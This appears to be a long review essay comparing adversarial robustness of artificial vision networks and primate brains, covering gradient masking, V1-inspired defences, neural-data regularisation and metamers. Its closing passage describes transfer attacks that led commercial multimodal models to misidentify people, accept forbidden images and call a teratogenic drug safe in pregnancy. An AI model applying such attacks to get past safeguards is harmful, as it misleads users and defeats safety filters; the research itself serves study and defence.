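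Overlapping codes cause errors outside object recognition, such as when flies confuse similar odours, so interference might also create weaknesses in decisions or language. An experimenter could test for these weaknesses by changing many details that are irrelevant to a decision. Each change would be too small to matter alone, but the experimenter would use a model to choose changes whose effects add up.

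## Do networks that copy parts of the visual system resist attack?

Researchers have copied several parts of the visual system into artificial networks to test whether these parts protect against adversarial perturbations. They usually made networks more accurate under standard attacks, but in several cases the gain shrank or disappeared when researchers used larger perturbations or designed an attack for the particular defence. Some of the copied parts had made a network's weaknesses harder to find without removing them. The brain could also appear robust partly because its weaknesses are hard to find.

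### Defences that hide the slope

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a network can look robust if its gradient is useless to an attacker, a problem called gradient masking. Small changes to ordinary pictures still cause errors, but following the gradient no longer finds those changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes of gradient masking and how an attack can overcome each one.

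One defence converted each pixel value into a row of ten on-off units, so that 0.66 became six ones and four zeros. Raising the value to 0.67 changes nothing, so the slope is zero and gives an attacker no guidance, even though raising it to 0.71 switches on another unit. An attacker can get around this by calculating the network's answer with the real conversion and the slope with a smooth substitute. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of about 8/255, the designers' own attack had left the network 50% accurate. The attack with the substitute reduced this to 0%.

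An attacker can overcome noise inside a network by averaging repeated measurements. Suppose that the true slope for one pixel value is 1, but noise makes each measurement of it vary with a standard deviation of 3. A single measurement has the wrong sign 37% of the time, the average of 10 has the wrong sign 15% of the time, and the average of 100 almost never does.

If each step in a long chain of computation shrinks the slope by 10%, only about 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps. Attackers can avoid this by approximating the chain or by searching over a different set of variables.

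Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training was among the defences that held up.

Warning signs of masking include a single-step attack working better than a multi-step one, or larger perturbations doing no more damage than small ones. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that a defence can pass such checks and still rely on masking. The best evidence comes from an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

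### A copy of primary visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first stage of several networks with a model of V1 and trained only the later stages. The model's filters respond to small patches of stripes, with orientations, sizes and spacings drawn from measurements in primates. Half of the units imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in a particular position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.

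The model also adds noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, as in recordings from awake monkeys. The average response is about 0.32 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57, larger than the response.

On ImageNet, the V1 stage raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under white-box attack from 16.4% to 51.1%. A network with adversarial training reached 52.3% under attack but only 62.4% on clean pictures, compared with 71.7% for the network with the V1 stage.

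To guard against gradient masking, the researchers calculated gradients through the V1 stage, averaged ten samples at every step, and confirmed that large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero. However, the attacks in the comparison were very small. Their L2 norms were 0.15 and 0.6, while adversarial training commonly uses 3, and no attack with a per-pixel limit exceeded 1/255. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how the two defences would fare against perturbations of the usual size.

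Most of the gain depended on noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points to about 20%, not much better than the ordinary network's. But when Dapello and colleagues trained the network with noise and switched the noise off during the attack, more than half of the gain remained. The attacker then had exact gradients, so noisy gradients can't explain the gain that remained. Training with noise probably led the later layers to learn features that withstand small disturbances.

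*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) suggests how noise helps these networks resist attack. In the V1 stage, small perturbations moved the activity no further than the noise already did for clean pictures. Later layers that have learned to ignore the noise should therefore ignore much of the perturbation too. A larger perturbation would push the activity beyond the range of the noise.

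Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 stage in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. They also replaced the V1 stage with wavelets, which are mathematical filters that require no measurements from monkeys. The table shows accuracy under projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks.

| First stage | Noise | Clean pictures | Gradient descent | AutoAttack |
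|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | Like that of neurons | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Wavelets | Same for every unit | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

At this size, the V1 model protected the network much less than adversarial training did. Wavelets with plain noise protected it better than the V1 model did, so closely imitating monkey neurons was not the most important factor. Noise was essential in both cases.

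AutoAttack is normally a stronger test than gradient descent, as it was for the network with adversarial training, but it did less damage to every network with noise. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports the same problem and gives a likely reason. Each attack in the package usually stops at the first wrong answer, but that error may be due to the noise, and the network may classify the same picture correctly the next time. The AutoAttack accuracy figures for noisy networks are therefore too high, and a better attack might lower the gradient-descent figures too.

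### Competition between neurons

Neurons in visual cortex inhibit their neighbours, whereas each unit in a typical network layer works independently of the others in that layer. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, used a form of sparse coding in which units compete. The internal state u_k of unit k changes according to

τ du_k/dt = b_k − Σ_{n ≠ k} G_{kn} a_n − u_k

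b_k measures how well the picture matches unit k's pattern, a_n is the activity of another unit n, and G_{kn} is the overlap between the two units' patterns. The constant τ sets how fast the unit's state changes. A unit becomes active when its state exceeds a threshold. Units with similar patterns inhibit each other most, so the unit that best matches the picture suppresses those with similar patterns.

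This competition makes each unit respond to a narrower set of directions. For example, two units with patterns 60 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.5. If we ignore the threshold, a picture that consists of unit 1's pattern in amount 1 gives unit 1 an activity of 1 and unit 2 an activity of 0. Without competition, adding a change of length 0.5 at right angles to unit 1's pattern, on the side of unit 2, would leave unit 1's activity at 1, because the change doesn't affect its weighted sum. With competition, the same change raises unit 2's activity to 0.58, which reduces unit 1's to 0.71.

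An attacker therefore has to make the picture resemble a competing unit's pattern to excite that unit strongly, so Paiton and colleagues predicted that attacks would look more meaningful. In one example, an attack that made the network classify a handwritten 1 as a 3 also made the digit look more like a 3.

One study compared networks with and without a competitive first layer, matched for accuracy and number of trainable weights. The attack could change an image by any amount and stopped when the network was 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong label. In all but one comparison, the attack had to change images more, on average, to fool the network with competition. This advantage was smaller for photographs than for digits, and smaller when more layers followed the competitive one. *LCANets++* (2023) reports that audio networks with competition in several layers resisted attacks better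 than those with a single competitive layer.

These results are weaker evidence than an adaptive attack would provide. When the size of the change isn't limited, an attack that follows a poor slope can still succeed by changing the image more than necessary, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The test also measured the change needed for high confidence, which is larger than the change needed for a wrong answer.

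Competition reduces the interference from overlapping features, but it can increase sensitivity when patterns overlap heavily. In the example with two active units, the steepest slope of unit 1's activity is 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the overlap. This is 1.15 at an overlap of 0.5 and 2.29 at 0.9, compared with 1 for an ordinary unit. When two patterns nearly coincide, a small change in the input can shift activity from one unit to the other. This fits *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020), where sparse coding's guarantees depend on keeping the largest overlap small.

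Noise may also explain part of the benefit in some designs. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), small groups of units competed and only the winner stayed active. Choosing the winner at random, with better matches more likely to win, made networks more robust than always choosing the best match.

### The fovea and the moving eye

The fovea, a small region near the centre of the retina, has densely packed light-sensitive cells, and a disproportionately large part of V1 processes its signals. Vision is coarser towards the edges of the visual field. Crowding also occurs there: the brain seems to combine information over large regions and loses track of how the parts of a picture are arranged.

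In *Foveation*, Pramod and Deza (2026) review attempts to build these properties into networks. Some researchers stretch the centre of a picture and compress its edges, or blur it more with distance from the centre. Others imitate crowding by replacing each outer region with a scrambled version that has the same texture, using larger regions further out.

Several studies in the review found that networks that copy parts of the visual system resist adversarial perturbations better than ordinary ones. One study imitated several eye movements and the visual system's enlarged representation of the centre of view, and still found a benefit when the attacker's gradients passed through the whole model. This makes gradient masking a less likely explanation. In other work, networks trained with simulated crowding coped better with geometric distortions than with noise-like ones, which is not encouraging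 for defence against adversarial perturbations. Pramod and Deza treat foveation as a possible but unproven explanation for human robustness.

Crowding and adversarial training may discard similar details. In one experiment, people made similar recognition errors with pictures generated from a robust network and pictures generated from a model of crowding. This doesn't show that crowding makes a network robust.

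The eye also makes tiny involuntary jumps (microsaccades). *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) points out that even the smallest of these jumps shifts the image by about the finest distance the fovea can resolve, and suggests that this makes vision more robust. Its defence gives a network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random shifts and noise. The defence then combines the answers from several layers using a rule that limits any one layer's influence.

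In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked this network with changes of up to 8/255 to 100 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack on a copy that simply averages the layers' answers, transferred to the real network | 32.6% |
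| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Plots of the loss around a picture showed why the standard attack had failed. The randomness covered the surface in spikes. Turning it off made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many runs also removed most of the spikes. The rule for combining layers hid the gradient too.

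The defence had seemed convincing before this test, partly because attacks without a size limit produced recognisable features, such as those of a cat. Attacks on robust networks often produce such features, but Zhang and colleagues show that attacks on a fragile network can too. Recognisable features in a perturbation therefore do not prove that a network is robust, including when the network has competing units.

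### Gap junctions in the retina

Gap junctions are channels that let electrical current flow directly between neighbouring cells. In the retina, they smooth out differences between light-sensitive cells and so reduce noise. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled a grid of such cells, one per pixel. The current from cell j into its neighbour i is

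I_ij = g (V_j − V_i)

where V is a cell's voltage and g is the strength of the connection. They simulated the grid for 300 milliseconds per picture and passed each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary network.

Three networks with this filter were 44% to 68% accurate on greyscale CIFAR-10 images when attacked with projected gradient descent, which changed each pixel value by up to 0.03. Adding random black and white pixels to the training images raised their accuracy to between 69% and 85%. But the attacker calculated the perturbations without taking the filter into account.

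The researchers then rewrote the filter as a chain of 600 steps through which gradients could pass. Attacks that used these gradients succeeded, and their perturbations resembled those for an unprotected network. Yue and colleagues conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

They suggest that the brain benefits from this masking because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. This argument is mistaken because an attacker needs only a good enough mathematical model of the retina, such as the 600-step chain, not nerve fibres from the cortex back to the retina.

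### Feedback and recurrence

Later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area influence one another repeatedly. Paiton and colleagues argue that this recurrence could make vision more robust, especially if the brain compares the picture with its own reconstruction of what is there. Their competing units make a simple version of this comparison. They also cite a network that classifies digits by trying to reconstruct them. Its designers proved that it has some robustness.

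Gradient masking is a particular risk with such designs because repeated computation creates long chains of operations that weaken or inflate gradients. One defence that Athalye and colleagues tested used a generative network to repair each picture before classifying it, much as feedback might correct an initial interpretation. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack and considered an attack through the repair stage impractical. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of that stage and reduced accuracy to 9%.

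Feedback would explain why extra viewing time helped people with the perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues used. But extra time made little difference with perturbations from robust networks, so feedback may correct weak misleading evidence without correcting changes that really resemble another animal.

### How much of human stability is masking?

The brain has the properties that hide gradients in artificial networks. Neurons either fire or don't, their responses are noisy, and their signals circulate through many loops. The eyes keep moving, and nobody can read out the connections. People could therefore have undiscovered weaknesses like those of a standard network.

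An attacker's lack of access to a viewer's gradient protects the viewer only while the attacker is searching for a picture that works. Once found, the picture will work whether or not anyone knows the gradient. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence does not become more robust by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

Noise and eye movements can also weaken an attack after someone has found it. Attackers can plan for them, as Veerabadran and colleagues did by shifting pictures at random during the search. If brains resemble the networks that Crawford and colleagues tested, eye movements protect people mainly from flaws unique to their own brains.

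Better representations probably explain a substantial part of the difference between people and standard networks. When Veerabadran and colleagues tried the same transfer attack on both, it swayed the network far more than people. The attack didn't use gradients from either, so gradient masking can't directly explain the gap, although the network's similarity to the attacked networks may explain some of it. People's advantage over robust networks is much smaller, a factor of about two in perturbation size.

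*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, an approach that also makes sense for the brain. Experimenters could measure the degree by testing networks under the same conditions as a monkey. They would take a standard network and a robust one, add noise like that of neurons, shift the pictures as eye movements do, and hide the weights. An attacker would have to fit a substitute model using only as many noisy responses as Guo and colleagues recorded from their monkey. If the standard network then looked as robust as the monkey, masking could explain the monkey's apparent robustness. If it still looked far more fragile, the monkey's neurons would have to represent pictures more robustly than the network does.

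The same experimenters could remove the obstacles to attacking the monkey one at a time, using an eye tracker to keep the picture still on the retina, averaging responses over many showings to reduce noise, and repeatedly refitting the model to improve its gradients. If the perturbation needed for a given effect kept shrinking towards the size that fools standard networks, the obstacles had provided most of the protection. If it levelled off at a much larger size, better representations would be the likelier explanation, provided the same procedure found the known weaknesses of the disguised networks.

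## Does matching a network to the brain make it robust, or the reverse?

Researchers can record the brain's responses to pictures and train a network to reproduce them, instead of copying chosen parts of the visual system. They then don't have to decide in advance which property of the brain matters. Networks trained this way resist attack somewhat better than standard ones, but adversarial training helps far more. Other researchers have studied the reverse and found that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception by several measures, though robust networks still classify many pictures differently from people.

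### Learning what looks alike to a mouse

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1 of mice that were viewing greyscale photographs. For each pair of pictures, they calculated how similar the population's two responses were:

S_ij = e_i · e_j

Here e_i is the response to picture i, minus the average response to all pictures and scaled to length 1, so S_ij is a cosine similarity. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 to label greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and, at the same time, to reproduce the similarities found in mice:

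loss = labelling loss + α [ arctanh(S_ij in the network) − arctanh(S_ij in mice) ]²

The constant α sets how much the mouse data counts, and the arctanh function gives extra weight to differences between similarities close to 1 or −1. Most pictures appeared only once, so the measured similarities were very noisy. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a model to the neurons and used its predicted responses instead.

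To measure robustness, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer to each of 1,000 pictures. The table gives the median size of these perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For adversarial training, it gives the value they quote for the best defence of the time.

| Training | Median L∞ norm | Median L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
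| With similarities from another network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | 0.029 | not given |

The mouse data raised the L∞ norm by about a third, but only to less than one brightness level out of 255. The figure for adversarial training is more than eight times as high. Shuffled similarities, which contain no information about which pictures look alike to a mouse, produced at least half of the gain from the mouse data.

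Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training against one kind of perturbation often protects poorly against others, while training with mouse data helped under both norms. It also helped more with random noise: at the highest noise level, the network trained with mouse data was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for the ordinary network.

### A rule that replaces the mice

A simple calculation on the pictures can serve the same purpose as the mouse data. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the similarities Li and colleagues used correlate at 0.83 with similarities between the pictures' pixel values. They replaced the mouse data with a rule based on pixel similarity. If the similarity of two pictures is above a threshold, usually 0.8, the network should respond to them alike. If it is below −0.8, the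 responses should be opposite, and otherwise they should be at right angles.

Networks trained with this rule resisted random noise, a transfer attack and an attack that uses only the network's answers about as well as networks trained with mouse data. Neither kind of network resisted SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel value or one frequency at a time. The rule therefore seems to capture most of what the mouse data contributed. Raw pixel similarities without the threshold gave no protection against the transfer attack, so the sharp distinction between near-duplicates and other pairs seems to matter.

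The rule mainly protected networks against finely detailed perturbations. Mouse data may work the same way, by making a network rely less on such detail. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* also reports that neural data makes networks more robust, but it separates this benefit from the level of detail a network relies on.

### Recordings from monkeys

Mice have much poorer vision than primates, so recordings from monkeys might be better training data. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network to label small greyscale photographs and to predict the responses of 458 V1 neurons from two macaques. The two tasks shared only the network's early layers. They then tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, that were absent from its training.

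The monkey data improved accuracy for nine of the 14 distortions, while shuffled data did not help. In another test, the researchers replaced the monkey with a network trained on distorted pictures. A second network, trained only on clean pictures but also to predict the first one's activity, became almost as robust as the first in most cases. The method can therefore transfer robustness from a system that has it. But these tests used ordinary distortions, and a network can improve on those without becoming much harder to attack.

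V1 may also be the wrong area to copy. *Monkey upload* argues that V1 neurons are very sensitive to slight changes in a picture because they respond only to simple features such as edges. It therefore aligns networks with several stages of macaque visual cortex. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used recordings from IT cortex, and their networks became more robust to attack and behaved more like people.

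Guo and colleagues' attacks on IT cortex suggest a limit to this approach, because the sites they recorded were slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. A network that copied single IT neurons perfectly would therefore probably have units no more robust than those adversarial training already produces. Any further protection would have to come from how the brain combines the neurons, which a network might not learn from the recordings.

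### What robust networks can't tell apart

Adversarial perturbations show that a network can be sensitive to changes that people ignore, but it can also ignore changes that are obvious to people. In the pentagon of five features, for example, an empty input and an input with all five features produce the same activity. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched real networks for pairs of inputs like these in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

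The researchers started with random noise and used gradient descent to change it until it produced nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural photograph did. All later layers then respond almost identically, so the network gives both pictures the same label. The researchers call the new picture a model metamer, and they asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. If a network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise its metamers.

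People recognised metamers made from the last layers of standard networks at close to chance, and many of these pictures looked like noise. Metamers from robust networks were easier to recognise, though still harder than natural photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not make metamers easier to recognise. Results were similar for networks that recognise spoken words.

However, greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared a network that had the V1 stage designed by Dapello, Marques and colleagues with one that blurs its signals before reducing their resolution. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the second network's metamers much more often. Copying V1 had made the first network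 harder to attack, but the changes it was insensitive to were less humanlike than the second network's.

Adversarial training can still leave a network with metamers that people don't recognise, because it penalises the network for changing its answer when a picture has barely changed but doesn't directly penalise it for keeping its answer when the picture has become unrecognisable. The metamers that people failed to recognise also tended to be unrecognisable to other networks. Much of what each network ignores is therefore specific to that network.

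### Sounds that separate two models

Robust networks can also be better models of the brain, but natural stimuli may hide the difference. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard and a robust version of a network that recognises spoken words. They used weighted sums of each version's activity to predict brain scans of people listening to natural sounds. The two versions predicted responses almost equally well, and their predictions were too similar for the scans to show which was better.

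The researchers therefore generated new sounds for which the two models' predictions were uncorrelated throughout auditory cortex. Each model's predictions still varied strongly from sound to sound. They then scanned six new people. The robust model predicted responses to the new sounds slightly better than responses to natural ones, while the standard model's accuracy fell almost to zero. The later version, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (2026), reports that the robust model was substantially better in every region tested.

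The method treats the two models equally, but the search may have affected one more than the other. If small changes to a sound shift the standard model's predictions more easily, the search can make the two models' predictions differ mostly by exploiting the standard model's errors. The result is good evidence that the standard model has such errors, but it doesn't show how often they would matter for other unusual sounds.

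Results for vision are mixed. Kong and colleagues found that robust networks predict responses in macaque V1 better than standard ones. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compared many networks and found that robustness to attack was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well a network modelled neurons' responses to naturalistic images. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine robust networks had diverged from standard ones without becoming more similar to macaque V4 and IT cortex. In *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, adversarial training made models of human brain scans more robust but less accurate.

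Some of this disagreement may come from the stimuli. The regression theory of Wang and colleagues explains how a model can predict responses to natural pictures well even when it is wrong about fine features. Tests that use only natural pictures may therefore miss much of the benefit of robustness.

### Pictures that divide robust networks

If adversarial training made networks see as people do, two robust networks should rarely disagree about a picture that people find clear. Reznik and colleagues searched for such disagreements among four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two based on self-attention.

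They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of random numbers and a description of the category. For each picture, they chose two classifiers and gave them different target categories, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. They then searched for a picture that minimised

loss = −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

Here p₁(A) is the probability the first classifier assigns to its target A, and p₂(B) is the probability the second assigns to its target B. The loss is close to zero only if both classifiers assign high probability to their conflicting targets.

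The search varied 128 numbers that control the picture's details and two that control the mix of the two categories. It tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. It needed no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it. There are six pairs of classifiers and 56 ways to assign two of eight categories. For each combination, the researchers kept the three pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most confidently, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

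Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, so that ten people saw each one. They chose between the two target categories with no time limit.

| Predictor of one person's answer | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Aimed at that classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine viewers | The same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Aimed at two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
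| 17 other robust classifiers | All | 67.3% on average |
| Another viewer | All | 81.3% on average |

The chance-level figures in the first row partly result from the design. The two classifiers gave opposite answers to every picture, and people could choose only between those answers, so each response agreed with exactly one classifier. The four classifiers therefore had to average about 50%, however well they agree with people on ordinary pictures.

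A single classifier could still have scored much higher, with the others scoring lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. None of the four classifiers matched real viewers' choices clearly better than the rest.

The agreement between viewers is more informative. People mostly agreed with each other about the pictures that divided the four classifiers. If all the classifiers had nearly human category boundaries, those pictures should have tended to divide people too. Even when all ten viewers gave a picture the same label, each classifier matched them only about half the time. Every classifier therefore makes confident errors on pictures that people find easy to sort between the two categories.

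The 17 other classifiers provide a fairer comparison with people, because the search targeted neither group. Their agreement with a typical viewer was 14 percentage points lower than agreement between two viewers. This gap probably doesn't apply to ordinary pictures, because the search chose pictures that divide two robust classifiers, and those are likely to be difficult for similar classifiers. If it had chosen pictures that divide people, as Wei and colleagues did with digits, viewers would probably have agreed less. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have weaknesses of their own that nobody has been able to target.

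Among the 17 classifiers, those that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training pictures, and the generated pictures can be far from those. Robust networks can therefore be good tools for changing what people see, as Gaziv and colleagues showed, and still place many category boundaries differently from people.

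### How far machines are from people

Even the best robust networks are still easy to fool with changes that people hardly notice. The most robust of the four classifiers, a self-attention network called Swin-L, labels 79.7% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy falls to 62.3% under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. For pictures of this size, that limit allows a total change with an L2 norm of at most 6.1. In the same comparison, the ResNet-101 falls from 71.0% to 42.2%. People have no equivalent figure because they can be tested only with transfer attacks.

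Bartoldson and colleagues found that, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rises with the size of the network and its training set but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too (summarised in Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*).

Zimmerli and colleagues compared people and networks on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. Six people chose among ten categories without a time limit and were more than 93% accurate at every strength of pattern, while several networks did much worse even with the faintest one. Training a network on such patterns helped, but not when the patterns appeared in new colours. The researchers did not optimise the pattern for each photograph, so the results do not show that people would resist a worst-case attack.

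Across the 36 networks and several kinds of change in these tests, a tenfold increase in network size lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by about 3.

Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, are vulnerable too. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, 2025) attacked two of them, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, with projected gradient descent. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on clean pictures but lost less accuracy under attack.

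Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They had no access to the models' weights, so they computed the perturbations by running projected gradient descent on several public networks that match pictures with captions. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify a person or accept forbidden images, the perturbations succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. In one example, a model misidentified a pictured drug that can cause birth defects, and so described it as generally safe to take during pregnancy.

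Keeping the weights secret did little to protect the commercial models from these transfer attacks, probably because their vision components are much more similar to the public networks than human vision is.
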